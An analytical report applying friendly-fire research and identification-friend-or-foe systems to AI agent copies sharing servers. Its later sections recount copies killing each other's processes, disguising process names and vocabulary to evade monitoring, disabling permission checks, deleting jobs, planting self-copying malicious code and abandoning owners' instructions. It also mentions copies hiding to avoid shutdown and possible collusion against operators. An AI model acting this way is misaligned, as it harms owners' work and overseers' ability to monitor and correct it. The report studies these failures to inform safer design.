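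*Friendly Fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task* (Helton and colleagues, 2015) tested a different idea, that people sometimes recognise a friend and shoot anyway because they can't stop themselves in time. Participants with infrared guns confronted research assistants who played friends or foes. The first experiment had seven participants and three proportions of foes, and the second had thirteen participants and two proportions. When most of the people they met were foes, participants shot more friends and fired at foes faster. The fastest shooters also made the most mistakes. With so few participants, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the direction makes sense because someone who has fired at almost everyone so far has to interrupt a habit to spare the next person.

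In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested an aid that recognised friends with a working transponder, a device that answers electronic queries, and labelled everyone else "unknown". An "unknown" could be an enemy or a friend with a broken transponder. The 24 participants did a simulated shooting task with and without the aid, whose reliability varied. The researchers told half of them how reliable it was.

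The researchers measured reliance by how much the aid changed a person's general readiness to shoot. People who were told how reliable the aid was adjusted that readiness more appropriately than people who had to learn it from experience. People who trusted the aid's answers tended to rely on it more, but believing it was reliable was not by itself associated with reliance. The sailors on the Gettysburg were worse off than the uninformed half of the participants, because they believed in a device that had stopped working.

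### Which conditions carry over to AI copies

The Office of Technology Assessment points out that people tend to form a guess and then look for evidence that confirms it. Copies probably do something similar, although the fear and tiredness that make soldiers jumpy have no obvious counterpart in them. A copy interprets new evidence in light of the text already in its context, so a warning about hackers could make an unfamiliar account look like a hacker's. An operator could test this by giving copies the same ambiguous log with and without the warning and comparing how many disable the account.

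A near miss in the Gulf War suggests how a false expectation can be corrected. Two Iraqi tanks had just crossed in front of an American unit when two more vehicles appeared, moving the same way. Radio reports had placed all other Americans behind the unit. A gunner noticed that the new vehicles' wheels glowed on the heat sensor, as those of American vehicles did, and called out to hold fire. The vehicles were American scouts. The gunner had noticed a detail that helped tell American vehicles from Iraqi ones, and an operator can ask a copy to look for a detail that would distinguish between competing explanations before it acts.

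It's harder to say whether a copy could develop something like the habit of firing, because it has no physical reflexes. But a copy that has stopped 40 faulty programs in a row has 40 examples of that action in its context, and language models tend to continue patterns in their context. That might make the copy quicker to stop the next program, even if another copy is running it.

Time pressure affects copies only in some jobs. The Patriot crew had a minute because a real missile would have arrived by then, and a copy that sees files disappearing faces a similar deadline, but many tasks have no such deadline. Even in war, the shooter in many of the Gulf War incidents was in no immediate danger and could have taken longer. A copy can also often suspend a program and restart it later, while a missile strike is irreversible.

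Not knowing that friends are nearby is the cause of friendly fire that carries over most directly to AI copies. The F-15 pilots thought no friendly aircraft had entered the zone, the cruiser's crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and the database copy in the shop doesn't know that another copy exists. In each case, those who believe they have nobody there mistake an unknown party for an enemy. The belief is also risky when it comes from a rule or a schedule, because schedules change. An operator who tells a copy that it is the only one on a server should expect it to treat any other copy it finds there as an intruder.

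Practical drift works differently in copies of an AI model. A copy doesn't pick up habits over months of service, but saved notes can pass shortcuts from one session to the next. Copies can also end up with different instructions when an operator updates one copy's prompt and forgets another's, much as the helicopter crews never learned about the second code.

The Black Hawk case also shows that a second opinion may not be independent, which is probably a worse problem for copies. The second F-15 pilot was supposed to check the leader's identification independently, but shared the leader's expectations and had already heard the leader say "Hind." If a copy asks another copy for a second opinion and passes on its whole context, the second will have the same weights and the same misleading evidence, so it will probably agree. A better check would be a copy that sees only the raw logs, or one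 that knows which other copies are running.

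## Identification friend or foe, from radar to software agents

The F-15s over Iraq, the Patriot batteries and the Gettysburg all had identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends an unknown aircraft a challenge that only a friend can answer correctly. AI agents could use the same method to avoid mistaking each other for intruders, but in military use many things have stopped friends from answering.

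### Asking an aircraft who it is

Early radar showed where an aircraft was but not which side it was on. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's report on friendly fire, describes the first remedies, which altered the radar echo. In 1937 the British ran a wire along the fuselage of a few test aircraft and switched it on and off in a set rhythm, so that each aircraft's echo grew and shrank on the screen. This worked for one aircraft at a time, but in a group the rhythms would have run together. Two years later the US Navy put rotating rods on a destroyer to similar effect, but an enemy could easily have done the same.

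Engineers then turned to transponders, which answer with a signal of their own. A modern military exchange has five steps:

1. An operator sees an unidentified contact on the radar and points an interrogator at it. The interrogator sends a coded challenge on one frequency.
2. The contact's transponder receives the challenge and checks that it is genuine. If it isn't, the transponder stays silent.
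3. The transponder works out a reply from the challenge and a secret key, and sends it on a second frequency.
4. The interrogator makes the same calculation and compares the results. A match marks the contact as a friend.
5. Without a valid reply, the contact remains unknown, and the crew has to decide what to do from whatever else it knows.

The FuG 25a, a German transponder of the Second World War, lacked the check in step 2 and answered any signal of the right form. The British built a device called Perfectos to send such signals, and their fighters flew towards the replies. Once the Germans realised this, they used their transponders much less, so more of their own aircraft went unidentified. Software agents have the same reason to check who is asking before they answer.

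### What encryption and a clock add

In Mode 4, the encrypted mode of the American Mark XII system, the interrogator sends a challenge containing an encrypted code. The reply is three pulses, sent after a delay that depends on the code. If there are 16 possible delays, an enemy without the key has a 1 in 16 chance of guessing the right one. The interrogator therefore sends several challenges, and the chance of guessing four in a row is 1 in 65,536. Replaying a recorded reply works no better than guessing, because the correct delay depends on the code in the new challenge.

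A small cryptographic computer does the calculation, and crews load it with a new key each day, according to BAE Systems' *Identification Friend or Foe (IFF)*. The daily change limits the damage if an enemy captures a working set.

A recorded challenge is more useful to an enemy than a recorded reply. If the key lasts all day and the system has no clock, an enemy can retransmit a genuine challenge and make friendly aircraft give themselves away. Including the time in the calculation makes an old challenge invalid. The cryptographic unit in General Dynamics Mission Systems' *KIV-78* supplies the time of day for this reason, along with the encryption. Mode 5, the successor to Mode 4, encrypts both challenges and replies, as DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5* explains. (DOT&E is the Pentagon's office for operational testing.)

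These protections also create new ways for friendly forces to fail identification. Wartime sets contained explosives so that crews could destroy them before capture, and many pilots pressed the wrong switch and blew up their own sets. A crew can't answer today's challenges if it has loaded yesterday's key or its clock has drifted too far. The Black Hawk crews had the code for the wrong zone, and the Gettysburg's sailors didn't know their equipment had stopped working.

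The Defense Science Board (1996) therefore wanted the armed forces to make sure that existing Mark XII sets worked and that operators knew how to use them, and to put off major improvements. Newer equipment also had faults. The 2009 edition of *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5* lists false targets, reliability below the required level, and track swapping, in which the label for one aircraft jumps to another. Track swapping may be worse than no reply, since it can mark an enemy as a friend. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 Identification Friend or Foe (IFF)*, from 2014, reports that many aircraft and radars worked together, but finds deficiencies when the challenges came from Patriot or from Aegis, the combat system on the Gettysburg. The details are classified, so outsiders can't tell whether the same faults contributed to the 2024 incident.

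### A tank device that cost too much

Ground vehicles had nothing comparable in the Gulf War, when crews painted an inverted V on their vehicles or waved red torches. In 1993 the US Army hired TRW to build the Battlefield Combat Identification System. Before firing, the gunner sent a narrow beam of very short radio waves at the target. A transponder on a friendly vehicle answered in code, and the gunner saw and heard one of three results, none of which meant "enemy": friend, friend at range, or unknown.

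The army supplied 1,200 systems to the 4th Infantry Division in 1999. At an estimated $100,000 per installation, equipping that one division cost about $120 million. Production ended in 2003 because of the expense.

The price was hard to justify partly because the equipment works only when the shooter has an interrogator and the other vehicle has a transponder. If half of an army's vehicles are equipped, a randomly paired shooter and friendly target will both have the equipment only a quarter of the time. If 90 per cent are equipped, both will have it 81 per cent of the time. An army therefore has to pay to equip nearly the whole fleet before it gets most of the benefit, and until then many of the vehicles that show up as unknown are its own.

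The Defense Science Board suggested the cheaper approach of giving the best equipment to the most effective shooters and the most valuable friendly targets. It also heard that the Pentagon was spending 10 to 20 times as much on knowing where everyone was as on identification devices, and thought this was the right emphasis. The mock battles in California support that view.

Replying to an identification request takes software almost no computing resources. Getting every program to take part is harder. If only some agents can reply, a missing reply doesn't prove that an agent is hostile, and a partly equipped army has the same problem.

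### What silence proves

Identification friend or foe (IFF) can confirm a friend, but it can't prove that a contact is a foe. Suppose a crew challenges 900 friends and 100 foes. Friends reply 95 per cent of the time, and foes never do. Then 855 friends reply, while 45 friends and all 100 foes stay silent. Friends therefore make up 31 per cent of the 145 silent contacts.

Now suppose that 990 of the 1,000 contacts are friends and 10 are foes. On average, 49.5 friends and all 10 foes stay silent, so the chance that a silent contact is a friend is 49.5/59.5, or 83 per cent. The equipment and the behaviour of each contact are the same as before, and only the mix of friends and foes has changed.

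In general, if a fraction *f* of contacts are friends and a friend replies with probability *r*, then

P(friend | silent) = *f*(1 − *r*) / [*f*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *f*)].

| Friends among all contacts | Silent contact is a friend, if friends reply 95% of the time | If friends reply 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 31% | 8% |
| 99% | 83% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 91% |

*Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* points out that where one side controls the air, any unidentified aircraft is likely to be friendly, so a missing reply probably doesn't justify firing. The Defense Science Board describes a contact that doesn't reply as "not a friend, but not necessarily a hostile", but "not a friend" is too strong in most of these cases.

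Repeating the challenge helps only if a friend's failure to reply was due to chance. If failures are independent, a friend misses two challenges in a row with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Where 99 per cent of contacts are friends, the chance that a contact silent both times is a friend then falls from 83 to 20 per cent. If friends fail to reply because they have a broken transponder or the wrong key, they will be silent every time and the figure stays at 83 per cent.

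### A machine full of friends

On a server where one operator runs hundreds of copies, nearly every process that a copy doesn't recognise belongs to another copy or to the operator's ordinary software. The bottom row of the table may be the closest match for such a server. If the copies have no way to reply, *r* is zero and silence gives no information, so the chance that an unknown process is friendly stays at 99.9 per cent. The database copy in the shop is in this position when it sees an account name it doesn't know.

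Stopping a silent process can still be right, because intruders can do great harm. Suppose that stopping a friendly process does 1 unit of harm and leaving an intruder alone does *H* units. In the 99 per cent case, stopping all the silent processes does 49.5 units of harm and leaving them all alone does 10*H*, so stopping them is worthwhile only if *H* is more than about 5. In the 99.9 per cent case, *H* has to be more than about 50. Armies face the same trade-off. The Defense Science Board points out that a force that never fires has no friendly fire but loses many people to the enemy. A copy usually has the third option of suspending the process while it finds out more.

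*f* should be the share of friends among the processes that arouse suspicion, which may be lower than the share among all processes. For example, a program that encrypts files at three in the morning is more likely to be hostile than a program chosen at random. Operators can estimate *f* from their own records by calculating what share of past suspects turned out to be theirs.

Justifying an attack requires evidence that the target is an enemy. Air forces look for this evidence in the radar echo, because the spinning blades of a jet engine shift the echo's frequency in a way that reveals the type of engine. However, quite different aircraft can share an engine, and in the Gulf War both sides flew some of the same equipment. An aircraft's origin is a more reliable clue. If radar has tracked it from an enemy airfield, few people would doubt that it's an enemy, but radar can lose it behind a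 mountain.

The second method suits computers well. An operating system records which program started each process and under which account, so a copy can often trace an unknown process back to its launch. If the operator's own launcher started it, the process is probably friendly even if it never answers. On Linux, this trail can also break when a program exits, because the system gives the processes it started a new parent.

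Mode 5 includes a final query before a weapon is fired, and a transponder replies to it even on standby. In software, a copy could make a similar check before stopping an unresponsive process by consulting the operator's register of running copies instead of relying on the process to reply. The register can identify a process that has crashed, was never given a key, or has disguised itself to avoid being shut down, as some copies have done in experiments.

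### What an agent's reply would have to prove

Knowing which side an aircraft is on is nearly enough in war, but software agents need to know more about each other. If the database copy challenges the process that keeps raising the connection limit, a useful reply would show that the process is a session of a known model, works for the shop's owner, has the task of keeping the web servers fast, and has permission to change the limit.

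Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, separate the identity of a model from that of an agent as somebody has configured it, of one running process, and of a grant of authority. The distinctions help to show what each piece of evidence is worth:

| What the reply must show | Possible evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | A fingerprint computed from the weights | Who is running it |
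| Which running copy | A short-lived certificate for one process | What the process will do next |
| For whom, and with what authority | A signed grant with an expiry time | Whether the action is wise |
| Which task | The task's name in the grant | Whether the copy is still working on it |

Whether another session is a friend depends on its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Knowing that it has the same weights is little help, because an intruder can rent the same model as the shop.

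### Signed identities

Copies can use digital signatures in place of the transponder's secret key. A copy holds a private key, and a registry publishes the matching public key. The challenger sends a random number it has never used before, the copy signs the number with its private key, and the challenger checks the signature with the public key. An impostor cannot reuse a recorded reply because the next challenge will contain a different number.

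Many agents have nothing like this. *Back to the Future*, from the American standards agency NIST, warns that the fixed keys many programs use to reach online services don't prove identity, since any program that gets hold of a key can use it. In a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6 per cent of organisations ran their agents on shared keys, and only 21.9 per cent treated agents as having their own identities. If ten copies share a key, a correct reply shows that one of the ten sent it, but not which one.

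*InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents on the internet, gives each agent a signed identity card:

card = Sign(identifier, public key, maximum permissions).

A global registry makes the signature. The identifier comes from the developer, the code and where the agent is deployed, so two copies of one program will have different identifiers only if the operator makes their deployments differ in some way. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) requires that IDs stay distinct even when somebody clones the agent, and that a helper's ID include a link to the agent that started it. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that anyone can enforce this without tying the key to hardware, because whoever copies an agent can copy its key too.

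Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* that each instance, roughly one chat session, get an ID. The ID has a part for the system, a part for the instance, and attached information such as past incidents and the IDs of the instance's parent and children. They suggest that a reloaded session keep its old ID, but that two branches of one conversation get separate IDs with a link to their common ancestor. Giving branches separate IDs would keep an operator from having two agents numbered 7 after a restart.

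Chan and colleagues list four conditions for a receiver to rely on an ID. The ID must arrive unaltered, its stated author must have made it, it must belong to the instance that presents it, and the receiver must trust the author. The third condition needs the most attention with copies, because an attacker can attach a genuine ID to another agent. A signature on the ID won't reveal this, but the challenge with a fresh number will, as long as the private key is still secret.

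A copy needs separate proof of its authority, especially when another copy has given it work. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) has each delegator sign a statement of who receives which permissions, when, and for how long. An agent may then do only what every unexpired statement in the chain allows. Suppose the shop's owner lets a lead copy change settings and restart servers, and the lead copy tells a helper that it may change settings and stop processes. Only the permission to change settings appears in both statements, so the helper can prove its right to adjust the connection limit, and anyone who checks the chain can see that it has no right to stop another copy. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, notes that cryptography can prevent a delegate from widening its permissions, although a model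 may have chosen those permissions originally.

A grant can also name who may accept it. In *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (2026), a token issued for one company's service is invalid anywhere else, which stops a dishonest recipient from replaying it to a third party.

Two copies can each present valid authority and still exceed it together. If the owner allows 100 for extra servers, and both copies check the balance at the same moment, they may spend 200. *Provable Authority* (2026) deals with this by reserving the amount before issuing a single-use credential.

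### How far the standards have come

Otsuka and colleagues rated ten standards and guidelines and found that none covers the whole life of an agent's identity. The most mature part of that coverage is proving which process is present. SPIFFE, a system that companies already use for ordinary software, checks a process's properties and issues it a short-lived certificate. OAuth, the standard behind "sign in with" buttons, handles one step of delegation well but not a chain of steps.

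In February 2026 NIST asked for public comments on how to identify agents and authorise their actions, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). Its basic questions included whether an agent's identity should last beyond its task and how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). The NIST centre in charge, the NCCoE, provides a summary of the comments on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* and is still accepting more. The project's first stage covers agents inside an organisation and leaves out unknown agents from elsewhere. This limits its use on the open internet but suits an operator whose copies mainly need to recognise each other.

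*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply OAuth and existing standards for software identity to agents without inventing new protocols. It is a draft in progress at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical rules. Reusing existing standards seems sensible for copies under one operator, because the operator already controls the launcher, which can issue each copy a key and a number when it starts. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) points out that a local identifier is enough to tell instances apart within one domain.

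### Whether models recognise their own output

Copies might not need credentials if they could recognise each other's writing. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500, and the researchers asked every model whether it had written each one. The models averaged 82 per cent accuracy on the short texts and 72 per cent on the long ones, below the 90 per cent they would have scored by always answering "no".

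When the models had to choose a text's author from a list of ten, they were right 10 to 11 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing. On the longer texts, 97.7 per cent of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, though those families had written only 40 per cent of the texts. The models seemed to associate good writing with famous names. GLM labelled nearly half the texts as its own, while GPT-5 almost never did so, in one case reasoning that it shouldn't claim authorship without being certain.

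Other studies disagree, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises three of them. One found that models had some ability to recognise their own text, which further training greatly improved. Another found that models simply picked the answer they thought best. The third had mixed results, with some models clearly better than chance.

A possible explanation is that models process their own text differently without being able to say so. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured entropy, which is lower when a model is more confident about the next word, as five models each processed all five models' answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model was most confident when processing its own answers. The effect was missing in models with about 2 billion weights and largest in those with about 70 billion. Models could also report when someone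 else had written the start of their answer, but they used a different internal mechanism for this, so a model can process its own text differently and still answer wrongly when asked who wrote it.

The models in these experiments are no longer the latest, and newer ones may do better, but that would not help much with friendly fire. A copy usually detects another through a process name, a changed number or a few commands, which provide far less evidence than 500 words of prose. Recognising the model also doesn't reveal which principal it is acting for, and an intruder may be using the same model. A model's sense of authorship can also be tampered with. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reports that researchers found a pattern of internal activity they could adjust to make a model believe or deny that it had written an arbitrary text.

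### Genuine copies that are wrong or hijacked

A valid identity shows who is acting and with what authority, but not whether the agent is reliable, a distinction that *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) stresses. Both copies in the shop could prove their identities and still keep resetting the connection limit, each with full permission.

A hijacked copy also passes the test. A copy that follows hidden instructions in a web page, for example, still has its private key and replies correctly. In the earlier example, 10 of the 1,000 contacts are foes. If 5 of those foes are hijacked copies that always reply, and about 940 friends also reply, a contact that replies is a friend with probability 99.5 per cent. A guard that ignored every process with a valid reply would still miss half the attackers.

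*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could use IDs to single out particular agents and their users, as the British did with German transponders. IDs could also make it easier for copies to collude against the people who run them, because the copies could prove to each other what they are.

Perhaps the most useful thing a copy can learn from an ID is whom to contact. In one of Chan and colleagues' scenarios, an agent malfunctions and disrupts several online services. Each service reports the ID to the company running the agent, which can see that all the complaints concern one instance and shut it down if necessary. In the shop, the database copy could similarly send the owner the other copy's ID and the time of each change, and leave the other process alone.

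## Escalation from interference to sabotage

A copy that can't identify the other parties on a system has to guess why its work keeps failing. If it guesses that someone is blocking it on purpose, it may start protecting itself in ways that can damage another copy's work. A dispute over a file or a setting can then escalate into attacks on the copies themselves. This has happened by accident, and Anthropic has also caused it deliberately in an experiment.

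### Copies in one directory

The accident involved Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic released to a small number of trusted partners in June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report published with the model, describes what automated monitors found when they searched most of its internal use before the release, including test runs, for worrying behaviour.

In one case, copies of Mythos 5 were solving maths problems, and a fault in the scaffolding sometimes started several of them in the same directory. These copies shared files, utility programs and a limit on how many requests they could send. Many killed the other agents' processes and tried to keep their own from being killed. Some disguised the names of their processes or started decoys, and some left scripts running in the background to kill duplicates.

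Some copies also wrongly assumed that an automated guardrail was scanning their written reasoning for certain keywords and stopping their processes when it found one, so they switched to what they called a "disguised vocabulary". The other copies were actually stopping the processes, so the new words could not help, but they could make the reasoning harder for people to monitor. The disguised process names had a similar drawback, since they removed a clue that might have shown other copies that a process belonged to a fellow copy.

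This incident is better evidence about the effects of missing information than most of the experiments are. Solving one maths problem doesn't prevent anyone from solving another, so the copies' orders were probably compatible, and the copies could disable each other. But they also competed for a limited number of requests, and scarcity can cause conflict even among well-informed copies. Anthropic doesn't say how many copies took part, which of them attacked first or what each one knew, so nobody outside the company can separate the effects of ignorance and scarcity.

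Anthropic found only this one case and calls such fights very rare. Their rarity is reassuring about the model's ordinary use, but it doesn't show how copies behave when they end up in the same place. If one session in 100,000 started in the wrong directory and half of those sessions led to a fight, fights would occur in only 0.0005 per cent of all sessions, but copies put together by mistake would still fight half the time.

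### Deleted jobs

A copy can destroy other agents' work without fighting them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's assessment of the risks from its models, summarises an incident on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task, and old instructions led the agent to start subagents with their permission checks switched off. People discovered this when one subagent deleted a large number of jobs.

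Anthropic believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs. The company can't confirm this because its monitoring covered neither the employee's sessions nor the subagents. It now has controls that would very likely have stopped the agent from switching off the checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover everyone who uses agents on sensitive clusters.

A user of OpenAI's Codex posted a similar story in June 2026, about an agent that cancelled its sibling agents' jobs on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. This is one person's account, and even if it is accurate, we can't tell from the cancellation why the agent did it. The agent might have thought the jobs belonged to a rival, were left over from its own earlier work, or had hung.

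In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes this to recent cybersecurity incidents, so the increase isn't evidence that conflict among copies is becoming more common. The report might not count such conflict as misalignment. It defines misalignment partly by what a reasonable person with full understanding would find unethical or clearly objectionable, and the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, takes this to exclude honest mistakes and a lack of information. On that reading, a copy is misaligned if it knowingly stops another copy to free up capacity, but not if it stops one it mistook for a fault, even though the logs could show the same command in both cases.

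### Three copies and three languages

Anthropic based its experiment on something it had seen in real deployment. In each run, three instances of one model worked through Claude Code, each on its own virtual machine. All three had instructions to rewrite the same application's Python backend, which ran on a fourth machine, but each had a different target language (Go, Rust or TypeScript). At first, no instance had any indication that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 for each of five models.

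All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own work and sabotaged the others by disabling their accounts, running programs that repeatedly stopped their processes, and planting harmful code, some of which copied itself.

Some of that code was disguised as another agent's. With three copies, this could draw one that had done nothing into the conflict. If the Rust copy plants such code under the TypeScript copy's name, the Go copy has reason to retaliate against the TypeScript copy, which would then see an attack with no apparent cause.

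Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out, for example by removing their access.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent refused to take any further part.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a resolution, by standing down or in some other way.
- **Not settled:** the conflict was still going on when the run ended.

| Model | How its 120 runs ended |
|---|---|
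| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Most ended by force or never settled |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most settled within two hours |
| Mythos 5 | 98 per cent ended in a truce, and most settled within two hours |

LobsterBlog, a personal newsletter, reports that 60 to 61 per cent of the two older models' runs ended by force and the rest stayed unresolved. That would leave about 47 unresolved runs for each model, consistent with the dozens that Anthropic reports.

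The 98 per cent figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one copy first won by force, then reversed what it had done, and the three agreed a truce. Anthropic counted these runs as truces because it classified runs by how they ended. The figure therefore measures how often the copies eventually made peace, and it could be just as high if they had attacked each other in every run. Fighting before a truce might still leave the program's owner with an hour in which nothing works. Anthropic warns that models that are better at carrying out tasks can also use force sooner.

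These copies had conflicting assignments, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of different information. Missing information may explain why they took each other for saboteurs, but their assignments also gave them a reason to work against each other.

The security specialists interviewed for TechRadar's *Why are 'paranoid' Claude agents launching a turf war* (2026) also emphasize different causes. Seemant Sehgal of BreachLock calls conflict foreseeable whenever autonomous systems have competing objectives and the means to act. Jeremiah Fowler of Black Hills Information Security thinks two agents could cause a security incident simply because neither understands the other's intent or authority. The experiment is consistent with both views because every run combined competing objectives with ignorance.

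### Truces and appeals to a human

The copies that stopped fighting usually did so after recognising that the others were following different orders and were not hostile. They had no special channel for communicating, so many wrote to each other in commit messages (the notes programmers attach to code changes) or left text files where the others would find them. They apologised, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 instance wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and that it had "behaved badly with the cloaked daemon" (a hidden background program).

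The order of these steps matters. A script that stops another copy's processes keeps running while its owner negotiates, so an apology does little good until the owner removes the script. A request for help also does little good if the copies keep fighting until somebody reads it.

In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 settled the conflict by holding a tournament to see which language made the program perform best. The Rust copy proposed objective tests that it expected Rust to win, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript copies lost, accepted the result and stopped following their original instructions.

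This ended the fighting, but the decision belonged to the owner, who might have wanted TypeScript because the staff already knew it. In that case, a speed test was irrelevant. When assignments clash, a settlement among the copies can be fair to all of them and still wrong for the person they work for. Passivity can be wrong for that person too, because it leaves the decision to whichever copy keeps going longest. Asking the person is slower but more likely to produce the right program.

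### When retaliation looks like proof

Copies that share one wrong assumption can escalate to sabotage even if each updates its beliefs correctly. Suppose a copy initially gives a 5 per cent chance that an unknown party is hostile, then finds that the party has interfered with its work. A hostile party would do this 90 per cent of the time and an innocent one 30 per cent, because innocent parties sometimes overwrite files by accident.

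By Bayes' rule, the odds of hostility after some evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by how many times as likely the evidence is from a hostile party as from an innocent one. The prior odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The interference is 0.9/0.3 = 3 times as likely from a hostile party, so the odds become 3 to 19, which is a probability of 3/22, or about 14 per cent.

At this point the copy is still fairly sure that the other party means no harm. To be safe, it puts its own version back and stops the process that replaced it. The other party then retaliates by stopping one of the copy's processes. A hostile party would do that 90 per cent of the time. The result now depends on how often the copy expects retaliation from an innocent party:

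- If it expects this 5 per cent of the time, retaliation is 0.9/0.05 = 18 times as likely from a hostile party. The odds become 54 to 19, and the belief in hostility jumps to 54/73, or 74 per cent.
- If it knows that innocent copies retaliate 80 per cent of the time when something provokes them, the ratio is only 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. The odds become 3.375 to 19, and the belief barely moves, to 15 per cent.

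| Belief that the other party is hostile | Copy expects innocent parties to retaliate 5% of the time | Copy expects them to retaliate 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5% | 5% |
| After the interference | 14% | 14% |
| After one retaliation | 74% | 15% |
| After a second retaliation | 98% | 17% |

The last row assumes that the second retaliation is as informative as the first. This overstates how informative the second is, because a party that has retaliated once will probably do so again whatever its motives.

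The copy in the left-hand column calculates correctly, and its 5 per cent figure may be right for innocent parties that nobody has disturbed. Its mistake is to apply that figure to a party whose process it has just killed. Even a careful copy can easily make this mistake, because its local information may not show that it provoked anyone. If it thought it was only clearing away a stalled program, the other party's response looks like an unprovoked attack.

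The copy needs only a little doubt about its own innocence to avoid concluding that the other party is hostile. If it thinks there is a one in five chance that it provoked the other party, it should expect an innocent party to retaliate 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 5 = 20 per cent of the time. Its belief in hostility then rises only to 42 per cent. That belief stays below one half as long as the copy expects an innocent party to retaliate more than about 14 per cent of the time, so it doesn't need a precise estimate of the true rate.

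The starting probability also matters. On a server full of friendly copies, where even a failure to answer a challenge proves little, it might be 0.1 per cent instead of 5 per cent. Interference and one retaliation would then raise it to only 54/1053, or 5 per cent, even with the wrong assumption about innocent parties. An operator can therefore reduce copies' suspicion by telling them that nearly everyone on the machine works for the same owner, if this is true, or how copies react when somebody stops their processes.

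These numbers are all illustrative, but an operator could measure the important one by stopping a copy's process in a sandbox, without explanation, and counting how often the copy retaliates.

The calculation also leaves out explanations that the copy hasn't thought of. In the maths incident, some copies blamed a keyword guardrail and weren't weighing a hostile party against an innocent one. Every killed process seemed to support their theory, although other copies produced the same evidence by killing processes. The two explanations differ in that a guardrail that reads reasoning would also stop copies working alone in their own directories, while another copy can only stop processes it has access to.

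### The security dilemma

Both copies in such a conflict may be reasoning in the same way. Suppose that each copy protects its work once it puts the chance that the other party is hostile above 10 per cent, and locks the other party out above 50 per cent. Copies A and B accidentally overwrite each other's files, and both raise their estimates to 14 per cent. A starts a script that stops any process that changes its file. The script stops one of B's processes. B expects innocent parties to retaliate only 5 per cent of the time, so it raises its estimate to 74 per cent and disables A's account. Neither copy was ever hostile, and neither thought the other was likely to be until A's script stopped B's process.

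Scholars of international relations call this kind of trap the security dilemma. A state arms itself because it is afraid, and its neighbours can't be sure the weapons are only for defence, so they arm too. Everyone ends up less safe, even if no state wanted a war. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

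When copies have administrator rights on a shared machine, whichever copy disables the other accounts first wins outright, so waiting is dangerous. Defensive measures can also be attacks. For example, a script that protects a file by stopping any process that touches it also stops another copy's work on that file. A copy can protect itself without threatening the others by keeping a backup on its own machine or working in a separate branch. An operator can also remove the advantage of striking first by not giving copies the power to disable each other's accounts.

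Copies should find the dilemma easier than states do, for two reasons. Copies have an owner who can settle the matter, whereas states have no government above them. A copy can also estimate how another copy would react to a killed process by asking what it would do itself. But this requires it to suspect that the other party is a copy, and in these cases it doesn't know that.

Agents that think alike can still betray each other. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. The agents could talk to each other, and they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards.

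### Why the copies went so far

The belief calculation explains how copies might come to see each other as enemies, but it doesn't show that this drove their behavior in the experiment. Other explanations are possible.

One possible explanation is that a copy pursues its task so narrowly that it treats anything in its way as an obstacle, hostile or not. The system card gives this some support. Mythos 5 occasionally takes reckless or destructive actions to reach a goal that a user has set, somewhat more often than Opus 4.8, while Anthropic found few worrying actions that the model took entirely on its own initiative. In one case, a subagent cited an instruction from its supervising agent as permission to edit a running job, although both agents had written that a human had told them not to. Measurements of the model's internal activity suggest that it sometimes registers such actions as wrong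 while it takes them.

In the code-migration experiment, a Mythos Preview copy similarly considered revoking the others' access. It noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues" and weighed that harm against an endless war that would leave the program unusable. It had already recognized the potential harm, so correcting its beliefs might not have stopped it. Narrow pursuit of a goal is a weaker explanation for the runs in which copies gave up, or conceded a tournament and dropped their orders.

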